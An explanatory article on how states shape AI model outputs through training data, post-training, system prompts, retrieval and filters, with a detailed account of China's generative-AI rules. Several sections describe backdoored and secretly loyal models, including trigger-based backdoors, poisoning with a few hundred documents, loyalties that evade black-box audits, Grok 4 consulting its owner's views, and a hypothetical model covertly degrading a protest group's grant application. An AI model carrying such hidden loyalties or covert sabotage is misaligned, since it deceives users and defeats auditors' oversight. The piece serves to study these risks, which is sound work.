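# Government-imposed behavior in AI models: when it is disclosed policy and when it is a hidden loyalty

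## How a government can shape what an AI model says

Government-imposed behavior in an AI model is behavior that a company builds into the model, or into the software around it, because a state requires or pressures it to. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Their answers depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on any instructions, documents and filters that the company running the service adds when the model is used. A government that wants a different answer about a disputed border or a serving president has to change one of these things, and it usually needs the company to do it.

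### What goes into the weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Most of that text is copied from the public web. The model learns grammar and facts from it, and also which account of an event is the most common.

A state can regulate the data used to train AI models. Under a Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a company that offers AI services to the public must sample every proposed data source and drop it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the Chinese internet regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan gave up "questionable data sources" and set stricter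 rules for its web crawling. Engineers and data suppliers do this work, and users cannot see it because nothing in an answer shows which pages the developer left out.

A government that controls its press can also influence pretraining without giving developers any orders. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training, with state-coordinated news, made up of about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and nearly 200,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of wording with that material, roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.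 Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, so a developer who only blocks official domains would miss them.

To test whether such text changes answers, the same team took Llama 2 13B, a small model with downloadable weights and little Chinese in its original training data, and trained it further on various Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions asked in Chinese more favorably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, so the effect can't be explained by Chinese-language text alone. Outsiders don't know the mix of data used to train commercial models and can't change it, so this experiment is only a rough substitute. Waight and colleagues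 also showed that commercial models complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory, at rates from 3 to almost 10 percent. They regard the influence so far as indirect and unintentional.

In smaller languages, state media face far less competition. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages in a large training collection, against well under 1 percent of the English ones. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. (Those figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year; the 2022 classification gives a rise from 33 to 82 percent.) The last jump seems to have come mostly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. Domestic censorship can also skew training data. *TildeOpen LLM*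 (2026) describes how Russian law suppresses contrary views on some subjects, which tilts Russian web text towards the official view, and the model's developers filter their data to compensate.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix that in post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then have people or other models score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers settle what the model refuses and how it talks about a government at this stage, so a state that dictates the scoring has considerable control over both. The State Administration for Market Regulation wants Chinese providers to train and examine the people who label data, to have an auditor approve every safety label, and to keep a bank of risky test questions. At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be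 free of 31 listed risks. That threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't meet it just by adding a filter.

A user can see that a model refuses a question, but not whether the cause is a law, the company's own caution or thin training data. Outside testers can narrow this down by comparing models and languages. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, testing eight of the models in both Chinese and English. The language of the question made much less difference than the developer's home country, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics. This suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the whole explanation, since the Chinese-made models would then have refused mainly in Chinese. The pattern fits deliberate choices by developers, though an observational study cannot establish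 that regulation caused them.

### What surrounds the model

The company running an AI service usually adds a system prompt, a text that users don't normally see, before the user's question. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant whose platform has instructed it to favor certain sellers, even when they charge more. The assistant may not follow the customer's wishes, because developers train models to rank instructions. In the order that OpenAI published in February 2025, the platform's instructions come first, then those of the developer building on it, then the user's.

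A ministry could have a company insert a sentence about the official name of a territory into the system prompt in the same way. One employee can add or remove it in minutes. Testers sometimes get a model to output its system prompt, and some companies publish theirs, but an outsider can't easily confirm that the published text is the one in use.

Many services also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a store of documents and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. A state could require the operator to leave banned sites out of the search or to put official sources at the top. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of sources matters, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. When the search drew only on state media from the country associated with the question's language, answers diverged across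 languages, most sharply when the articles were those the country publishes in English for foreigners. Pooling the state media of all the claimants made answers more consistent, but they agreed less with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. Newer models may behave differently. Users can inspect retrieval more easily than the system prompt because many services list their sources, although users can't see from the list what the search left out.

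Finally, an operator can install a service filter, software that blocks questions or answers without changing the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They sent each one 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, 240 in all, repeated the set five times, and recorded the traffic between the company's servers and the browser. The filters acted on the question before the model had produced anything, around the web search, or on the answer. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14. Blocks on questions hardly varied between runs, but blocks on answers did vary because they depend on what the model happens to write.

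Ablove and colleagues recorded a case in which a filter hid the model's answer from the user. When asked who leads China, the model behind Alibaba's Qwen service answered normally, naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent the answer to the browser. The user instead saw a notice about a connection problem and a warning of inappropriate content. The user could at least tell from the warning that something had intervened. DeepSeek shows no such warning when it blocks a question, and Ablove and colleagues needed the traffic records to distinguish these blocks from refusals that the developer had trained into the model.

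### Open weights and hosted services

How far each of these measures reaches depends on how the developer releases the model. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The download includes whatever pretraining and post-training put into the weights, but not the company's system prompt, search engine or filter. So a state that relies on filters controls what users of the service read, but not what a copy in another country produces. To affect those copies, it needs the developer to act during training.

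Open weights also help testers, who can put thousands of questions to a copy that never changes, inspect its internals, and try to train away an unwanted behavior. But they still don't have the training data or the developer's reasons. With a hosted service, testers see only the finished text, and the operator can change the service overnight or vary it by the user's country.

### From published statute to gag order

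States also differ in how openly they give their instructions. From the most open to the most hidden, the main instruments are these:

1. A published statute, which anyone can read. China's Interim Measures of 2023 oblige generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".
2. A technical standard, which turns general duties into tests and thresholds. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 5 percent limit on bad content in a data source is one.
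3. A purchasing condition, which binds only companies that want to sell to the government. A US executive order of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality.
4. An unpublished instruction, which reaches only the recipient. Readers of the scripted Chinese newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues collected saw the articles and not the directives behind them.
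5. Private pressure, with no binding order at all. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a congressional committee in 2024 that Biden administration officials had pressed the company for months to remove some posts about Covid-19.
6. An order under a gag, which the recipient may not reveal. British law lets the Home Secretary require a communications company to build a capability into its systems, and forbids the company to disclose the notice without permission.

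Even at the top of this list, people may know that a rule exists without knowing what it requires in detail, and they may know both without being able to tell that the rule shaped the answer they are reading.

### Backdoors, attacks and orders

Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behavior that appears only under a certain condition. Someone trains the model to behave normally on almost every input and to do something else when it meets a trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the example of a model that inserts vulnerable code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026. Whoever plants a backdoor of this kind chooses both the trigger and the response in advance.

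*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that a constant political slant is easier to catch than a backdoor, because evaluators can find the slant by asking about politics repeatedly, while a backdoor can stay dormant throughout those tests. Backdoors are also easy to plant. The paper cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an intentional and undisclosed orientation towards one actor's interests. Such a loyalty may work through a backdoor but doesn't need a trigger.

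Most of this research is about attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service that seeds the web with poisoned text or an employee who abuses access. Banerjee and Aarne explain that an outside attacker can't control whether the text will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect, and can't reach most post-training data without inside help.

A government that gives the developer an order has none of these problems. The developer's own authorized staff choose the data, run the training, check that it worked and approve the release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and signed copies of the weights, which help to show that only authorized people changed the model, but in this case authorized people did make the change. The Chinese standard has providers inspect their models for backdoors, which is a sensible guard against intruders but gives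 the public no protection against a change that the state itself ordered.

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". By this definition, a secret change violates integrity even if it is authorized, as a change made under government orders can be. Such a change has more witnesses than a break-in, because managers, lawyers and engineers know about it, and any of them might talk unless the law forbids it. Everyone else has to judge from the model's answers and from whatever the government and the company choose to publish. Can people find out when a state has shaped what an AI model tells them? If they can't, how does that model differ from one secretly built to serve the state?

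## What makes an imposed behavior a loyalty, and what makes it secret

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and if nobody discloses this to operators, auditors, users or other affected people while the model is in ordinary use. The actor, which they call the principal, may be a state, a company or a single person.

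A political slant that a model absorbs from its training text without anyone intending it is not a secret loyalty. An ideology that an extremist trains into a model isn't one either, because an ideology is not an actor with interests of its own. A loyalty that the developer has written into its model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, is open rather than secret. Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to deal with open loyalties. They also call for technical defenses against secret loyalties, which are designed to escape all three.

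Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, draws a similar line, using the term "singular loyalty" for systems that openly obey one leader. In one of its scenarios, a military replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. A secretly loyal system appears to serve the institution that runs it but works for somebody else. In Forethought's scenarios either kind can carry out a coup, so disclosing a loyalty doesn't make it harmless.

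Kwon and colleagues also sort secret loyalties by two kinds of breadth. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty takes effect. A narrow loyalty activates only on a password or some other fixed signal, while a broad one leads the model to check every conversation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth describes what the model then does, from producing one output that its makers chose in advance to choosing for itself whatever would help most. Even a narrow loyalty can be hard to detect from outside, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found with models trained to have one.

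A state's demands on a chatbot could vary widely in how often they affect its behavior and how much choice of action they leave it. A canned reply to questions about one protest is rarely triggered and leaves almost no choice. A model that gives the official account of anything to do with the economy does so far more often, but still has little choice of action. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an imaginary model trained for Kim Jong Un. It stays helpful and harmless on 99 percent of queries, but nudges users towards Pyongyang's framing when they ask about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The author counts this as a secret loyalty, although the model only chooses its words. Its transcripts could be identical to those of a model required by a published law to present the official view.

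### Deliberately caused: the case of Grok 4

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". Another user reported a run in which the model searched for Grok's earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the pattern also appeared with abortion and immigration,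 but not with a question about the best type of mango.

xAI does not seem to have intended Grok to look up Musk's views. The system prompt, which Grok would readily repeat, did not mention Musk and instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for his opinion when asked for its own. One comment in the model's reasoning, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, fits that guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". On July 13, xAI wrote in the system prompt that this was not the policy it wanted. On July 15, it gave much the same explanation as Willison and added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

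The evidence for intent is thinner. The Daily Herald's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* refers to Musk's deliberate efforts to mold Grok into a challenger to what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy. But wanting a chatbot with different politics is very different from training it to consult him. xAI had not published a technical document describing Grok's training, as other developers do for their models, so outsiders couldn't rule out that some of the training had rewarded agreement with Musk. An accident seems much more likely based on the public evidence.

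*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a motivation from its content. A model could become loyal to a chief executive by accident if "do what the boss would like" happened to predict what its training rewarded, and the essay suggests that something like this may have happened with Grok. By the full definition, an accidental loyalty isn't a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues' abstract gives a shorter version that does not mention intention, and it cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views. A user who gets the slanted answer can't tell whether the loyalty was intended or accidental.

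When a government is involved, whether a slant is intentional often depends on what happens after someone discovers it. Waight and colleagues, for example, regard the slant that a model can pick up from scripted Chinese news as unintentional. But if a developer measured that slant, planned to remove it, and then left it alone because a ministry asked, it would be odd to keep calling it an accident, even though the weights had not changed. The sensible reading of "deliberately caused" includes keeping a tendency on purpose. By that standard, xAI's quick correction counts in its favor.

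### Following a rule, favoring a government, acting for it

Obeying a law is not obviously a loyalty. If a court bans publication of a crime victim's name and a chatbot declines to give it, a state has imposed the behavior, but the behavior protects the victim. If all legal compliance were loyalty, every law-abiding model would be loyal to every state in which it operates, and the word would be useless. Forethought recommends training AI systems to comply with the law as a safeguard against coups, since a leader who wants to seize power may have to give illegal orders.

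Some rules serve a particular actor. A ban on describing protests against the president helps the president, even if lawmakers justify it as protecting public order. A model can serve that president in at least three ways, which differ in how the model behaves when circumstances change.

A model that only follows the rule declines to discuss the protests. If the president later decides that talking about them would embarrass a rival, the model keeps declining until someone changes the rule and retrains it. A model that favors the president's government speaks well of it on subjects that no rule covers. Developers can produce such a preference without visible propaganda. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions and removed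 every explicit reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining text still favored the UK. But the essay notes that naming the UK as a favorite country is far from covertly working out how to advance British interests.

A model that acts for a government on its own judgment needs some idea of who the principal is and what the principal wants now, and it has to decide whether it can act without being caught. If asked to edit a grant application from the protest's organizers, it might make the application slightly worse, even though no one had given it a rule about grant applications.

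Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "loyalty". *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* applies it only to models that care about the principal's interests because they are the principal's. In its example, the principal cares about animal welfare. A model that values animal welfare for its own sake will help this person without being loyal. A loyal model promotes animal welfare because the principal wants it, and would presumably stop if the principal no longer did. Banerjee and Aarne also use the term narrowly. They rank systematic political bias, simple backdoors and secret loyalties in order of increasing sophistication, consider bias the least worrying, and reserve "secret loyalty" for models that scheme for an attacker without needing a trigger. Kwon and colleagues use the term more broadly. Their map can include a model with a fixed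 trigger and a fixed output, provided that someone built it to advance the principal's interests.

On the narrow view, most state mandates produce no loyalty, because they prescribe outputs and don't try to create allegiance. That view helps in judging how much damage a model could do on its own initiative. The inclusive view is better for asking what people can know. A chatbot can mislead someone about a protest without any notion of whom it is helping.

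### What a government can disclose, and to whom

A government can disclose a ministry's power to give orders to AI companies, the rules that models must follow, or a rule's effect on a particular answer. People who know only about the power can campaign against it, but they can't tell what it has changed. If the rules are public, lawyers can challenge them and testers can check for their effects. Users know that a rule shaped a particular answer only if something tells them, and they can then look elsewhere.

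A rule can be public without its effect being visible to users, and the effect can be visible without a public rule. Anyone who opened Grok 4's displayed reasoning could see it searching for Musk's posts, although there was no rule to publish. Conversely, a chatbot could apply a statute published in an official gazette and never mention it.

Who is told about a behavior matters as much as what they are told. Operators run the service, auditors examine the model, and users read the answers. The "others affected" include people who may never use the chatbot, such as the organizers of a protest it won't discuss. Kwon and colleagues include this last group in their full definition but not in their abstract.

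Their list also leaves unclear whether a secret loyalty must be hidden from all these people or only from some of them. If it had to be hidden from all of them, a government could never create one with the operator's help, since a company that carries out a ministry's order on its own hosted service knows about the order. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* goes further and defines secret loyalties as concealed from other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". This suits its focus on spies and rogue insiders, but it excludes any scheme in which the state and the developer cooperate. It is better to read the list as "any of these groups" and then specify which groups do not know about the loyalty. With open weights, for example, the developer may know about it while a foreign company that downloads and operates the model does not.

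Forethought proposes that people should always have access to the model spec of any system they interact with, and that the spec should contain no provisions for influencing them without their knowledge. Users could then learn of a government-imposed rule by reading the spec, even if individual answers were not marked. This would work only if the spec were complete, with no government instruction left out.

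### Lessons from secret law

Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about laws. Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, held in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a legal system fails if it decides everything case by case instead of by rules. He also wanted the rules made known. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* reads him as implying that, even for laws that don't regulate citizens' behavior, only something like an emergency could justify secrecy. His example was secret research into a new weapon.

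An order to an AI company fits this scheme awkwardly. It binds the company, which has received it, but requires nothing of users, who won't be punished for breaking a rule they couldn't read. An official could therefore argue that the order has reached everyone who must obey it. Fuller's exception, however, gives the official little help, because a standing ban on discussing a protest is hardly comparable to wartime weapons research.

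Legal scholar Dakota Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) defines secret law as legal authority that requires compliance but that officials classify or otherwise withhold from the public. In *On Secret Law* (2016), he argues that a law must be shared with the officials who administer and oversee it, and with the people who are subject to it or whose government is subject to it. That includes the chatbot's users. They don't have to obey the order, but their government has to answer to them for it, and they can't question the order if they don't know it exists.

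Rudesill found secret law in all three branches of the US government, including in classified addenda to congressional reports. He argues that the American constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the norm against secret facts. Under the same distinction, police could have an informant's address removed from a chatbot's answers without making the address public, but hiding the rule that lets them demand such removals would be much harder to justify.

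Governments can also keep their interpretation of a published law secret. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes secret rules, directives and legal interpretations behind American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. When an official reinterprets a statute in secret, the published text stays the same, so a citizen who reads it learns little about what the government now does.

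A law can go unnoticed without being secret. In *Secret Law Revisited*, Nelson (2019) takes up the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of secret law and distinguishes secrecy from obscurity. An obscure law becomes objectionable when its obscurity defeats citizens' evident interest in being informed. A government might reply that most people would accept its order if they knew about it. This reply appeals to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical publicity, as opposed to actual publicity, and only actual publicity counts as disclosure to users or auditors.

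In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Rudesill proposed a partial form of disclosure. The Justice Department could post a notice whenever it issues a new secret opinion, so that citizens could ask Congress to review it. Congress would see all secret law, and secret laws would expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. If the government posted similar notices about its orders to AI companies, people would know that it had used its power, but not how.

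### Can a published mandate be a secret loyalty?

The case for answering no is simple enough to set out in steps:

1. A loyalty is secret only if someone conceals it, or fails to disclose it, to operators, auditors, users or others affected.
2. A government that publishes a mandate discloses it to all of these people.
3. A model that only follows the mandate has no orientation towards the government beyond what the published text describes.
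4. Therefore a model that only follows a published mandate has no secret loyalty.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but vague laws cast doubt on the claim that the text describes the model's whole orientation. Nobody can tell from a duty to uphold "core socialist values" how a chatbot will answer a question about a strike. Someone has to turn the phrase into training examples and tests, and in practice the model follows those decisions. Forethought sees a related danger in training AI systems to act on what a spec's writer intended, because the writer could have intentions that nobody else can find in the text.

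A law can be vague without being secret, however. Ordinary law is full of phrases such as "reasonable care", and courts define them in judgments that anyone can read. If a regulator publishes its tests, or companies publish how they apply the phrase, the law's vagueness doesn't make the behavior secret. If officials settle the details in private, the objection holds, but only against those details, and the arrangement is best described as a public mandate with a secret rule for applying it.

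Publishing a law may also fail to inform a model's foreign users. *Access, Promulgation, and Propaganda* describes the ideal of publicity in legal philosophy as the state publicizing valid law to everyone subjected to it. By this ideal, China owes no notice to a student in Brazil who uses a homework app built on a Chinese open-weight model, because the student isn't subject to Chinese law. But Kwon and colleagues' definition covers users wherever they live, including this student. To look up the published law, the student would have to know which model the app runs on, where it came from and which law to look for, and the app may reveal none of this. The app's operator is the obvious party to pass the information on. If it doesn't, a loyalty that is open in China can be secret, for practical purposes, from users abroad.

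The lack of any mark on individual answers is the weakest of the three objections as a matter of definition, though it may be the one users feel most. Someone who has read the law still can't tell whether it shaped a given evasive reply. But only the model's orientation has to be disclosed, and a reader who knows that a political party owns a newspaper doesn't need a warning on every article to know its politics. An unmarked answer under a published rule can mislead someone without amounting to a secret loyalty. A notice on the answer, of the general kind OpenAI has committed to, would fix the problem.

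### One evasive answer, five origins

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened at a march in the capital last Saturday, which the government had banned. The chatbot replies that it has no reliable information about the event and offers to help with something else. In fact its search tool has found dozens of reports. The words are the same in each of these versions:

- **Published rule with notice.** A statute forbids AI services to describe banned protests, and a line under the answer names the statute as the reason for the omission.
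- **Published rule without notice.** The same statute applies, and nothing accompanies the answer.
- **Unpublished instruction.** A public law lets a ministry issue directions to AI companies. The ministry sends one about the march and doesn't publish it.
- **Private phone call.** An official rings an executive, calls coverage of the march unhelpful, and mentions that the company's operating license is up for renewal.
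- **Gagged order.** A minister orders the company to suppress the topic under a public statute that also makes it a crime to reveal the order.

| Version | Deliberately caused | Advances the government's interests | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule with notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published rule without notice | Yes | Yes | Only the effect on this answer |
| Unpublished instruction | Yes | Yes | The rule and its effect |
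| Private phone call | Yes, by the company under pressure | Yes, along with the company's own | The pressure, the request and its effect |
| Gagged order | Yes | Yes | The order, its content and its effect |

The table uses the inclusive view of loyalty, under which a fixed evasion can qualify. Under the narrow view, none of the five qualifies, because the model isn't using its own judgment to pursue the government's interests. The table also relies on the assumption that suppressing news of the march helps the government. If the statute protected the identities of injured children, the second column would be open to dispute.

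With a notice, the model has at most an open loyalty. The chatbot's claim to have no information is still false, but the notice below it corrects the claim and refers the user to other sources. Without the notice, a user at home who knows the statute can suspect that the chatbot is withholding information, and a tester can confirm it by asking about both permitted and banned marches. The last part of the definition is therefore not met at home, but it may be met for a user abroad who doesn't know the statute exists.

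The unpublished instruction meets the whole definition for users, the march's organizers and independent auditors, but not for the operator, who received the instruction. People know the ministry has the power to direct companies, so a suspicious journalist at least knows which ministry to ask.

It is hard to establish whether the official's phone call caused the behavior. The executive could have refused, and might have avoided the subject even without the call. If the call did change the decision, the company deliberately caused the behavior and the government is the behavior's principal, even though no one issued an order. The engineers who make the change may know only that management wants fewer answers about the march. The call leaves no document to leak and no statute to repeal, so the public has less information than it does with the gagged order.

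The order with the gag meets the definition for everyone outside the small group who handle it, even though the statute behind it is public. It also leaves the company in a worse position than the phone call did. If an auditor asks whether any government has shaped the model's answers, an executive who took the call can legally say yes and risk the license, but an executive under the gag would commit a crime by saying yes.

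## Published content rules: China's requirement of core socialist values

China's rules for chatbots are the fullest example of a published state mandate. Their first requirement is that chatbots uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, patriotism, democracy and the rule of law. Officials and companies have added a national standard, a filing system and official tests to make this vague phrase usable. The public can read the law and the standard but sees very little of the tests.

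### The Interim Measures of 2023

Seven Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The law took effect that August, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, carries an English translation. Under Article 4, anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The article bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect copyright and privacy, and take steps to make their services more transparent and their answers more accurate, which are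 requirements that would be familiar in many countries.

The ban also covers anything other Chinese laws prohibit, so it can change without an amendment to the Measures. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, describe a law in force since the summer of 2026 that makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instill ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. A chatbot provider presumably now has to consider whether an answer about Tibetan-language schooling could break that law, although nobody has amended the AI rules.

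The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures therefore do not cover a bank's internal assistant or, as worded, a Chinese chatbot offered only abroad. If a foreign service available in China breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

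Article 9 makes providers responsible for generated text as its producers, which gives them a strong reason to block too much rather than too little. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. The duty therefore applies to the model's weights as well as its filters. Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious.

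### Thirty-one risks and ten thousand keywords

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued a national standard to give companies a way to test compliance with Article 4. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values and largely repeat the bans in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

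A provider prepares for its safety assessment by building a keyword library and several banks of test questions. The standard gives these minimum figures:

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updates and pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly updates |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly updates; at least 90 percent of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
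| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Monthly updates; at least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | Monthly updates; no more than 5 percent refused |
| Training data | 4,000 items of each type, checked by hand | Text, images, audio and video | At least 96 percent acceptable |

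For each test, the provider samples at least 1,000 general questions for people to check, at least 1,000 for software to check, and at least 300 from each refusal bank.

The keyword library has no minimum for commercial or privacy risks. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise noticed the same emphasis in the 2024 draft and concluded that political censorship was the standard's bottom line. That seems right, although the discrimination risks get almost as much attention.

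The questions that a model should not refuse prevent a developer from passing by training the model to avoid China altogether. The answers must also be free of the 31 risks, so the developer needs a model that will discuss the political system within those limits. A user is less likely to notice the limits in a fluent answer than in a refusal.

The standard is legally only a recommendation. Developers run its tests themselves or can hire an agency to do so, though Bit Wise reports that almost none had hired one by 2024. In practice they treat the standard as close to binding because they need the test results for their filing with the regulator. They may also need to exceed its pass marks. According to NetEase, provincial offices of the CAC often expected more than the draft required, and it recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and a refusal rate of 97 percent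 instead of 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making the requirements look strict. If it is right, though, the public can't learn from the published numbers what officials actually demand.

### Filing and official tests

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, that covers nearly every public chatbot. Scholars have disagreed about whether these requirements amount to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies merely registered their assessments with a local office, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

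The lawyers whom Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed between April and June 2024 described two procedures running side by side. The older one, for algorithms in general, is largely a formality. The newer one, for generative models, has no separate basis in the text of the Measures and is much harder. Their accounts differed on details, but the usual sequence was roughly this:

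1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm registration.
2. For a public product, it submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial regulator test accounts, so that officials or an agency working for them can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again, sometimes several times.
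5. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the service appears on a public list.

This is closer to licensing than to registration, since officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they approve of its answers. The CAC had published nothing about what the inspectors ask. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that they asked about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round for reasons it could not determine, and passed after some guesswork. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* adds that officials examined training data and safety procedures, but it draws on the same Financial Times report, so the two accounts don't corroborate each other.

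A company whose model falls short can always try again, so there is no formal failure to announce. The regulator announces only the models that pass, so outsiders can't tell how many others are stuck in the process or which answers are delaying them.

The list of successful filings grew from 190 entries in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, the latter figure from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model someone else had filed.

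These applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. With this disclosure, a student in China can find out which model a homework app runs on and check that the regulator has accepted it, but can't tell from the number what the company changed to get it accepted.

### Companions and other additions in 2025 and 2026

On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other bodies published the final rules for humanlike AI, which took effect on July 15. They apply to services, such as AI friends and virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research among the exclusions in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction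 Services* (2026). Companion services also remain subject to the 2023 Measures.

Article 8 repeats the political bans and adds "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Party's version. It also forbids providers from encouraging self-harm, manipulating users emotionally or making them dependent. Another article bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. A parent could welcome most of these rules without realizing that they also control what the companion may say about history.

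Training data for AI companions must now conform to core socialist values too. The December 2025 draft would also have required the data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but Latham & Watkins' account of the final article mentions only the values. It is hard to test whether a dataset meets either requirement, and Geopolitechs expected companies to struggle with this.

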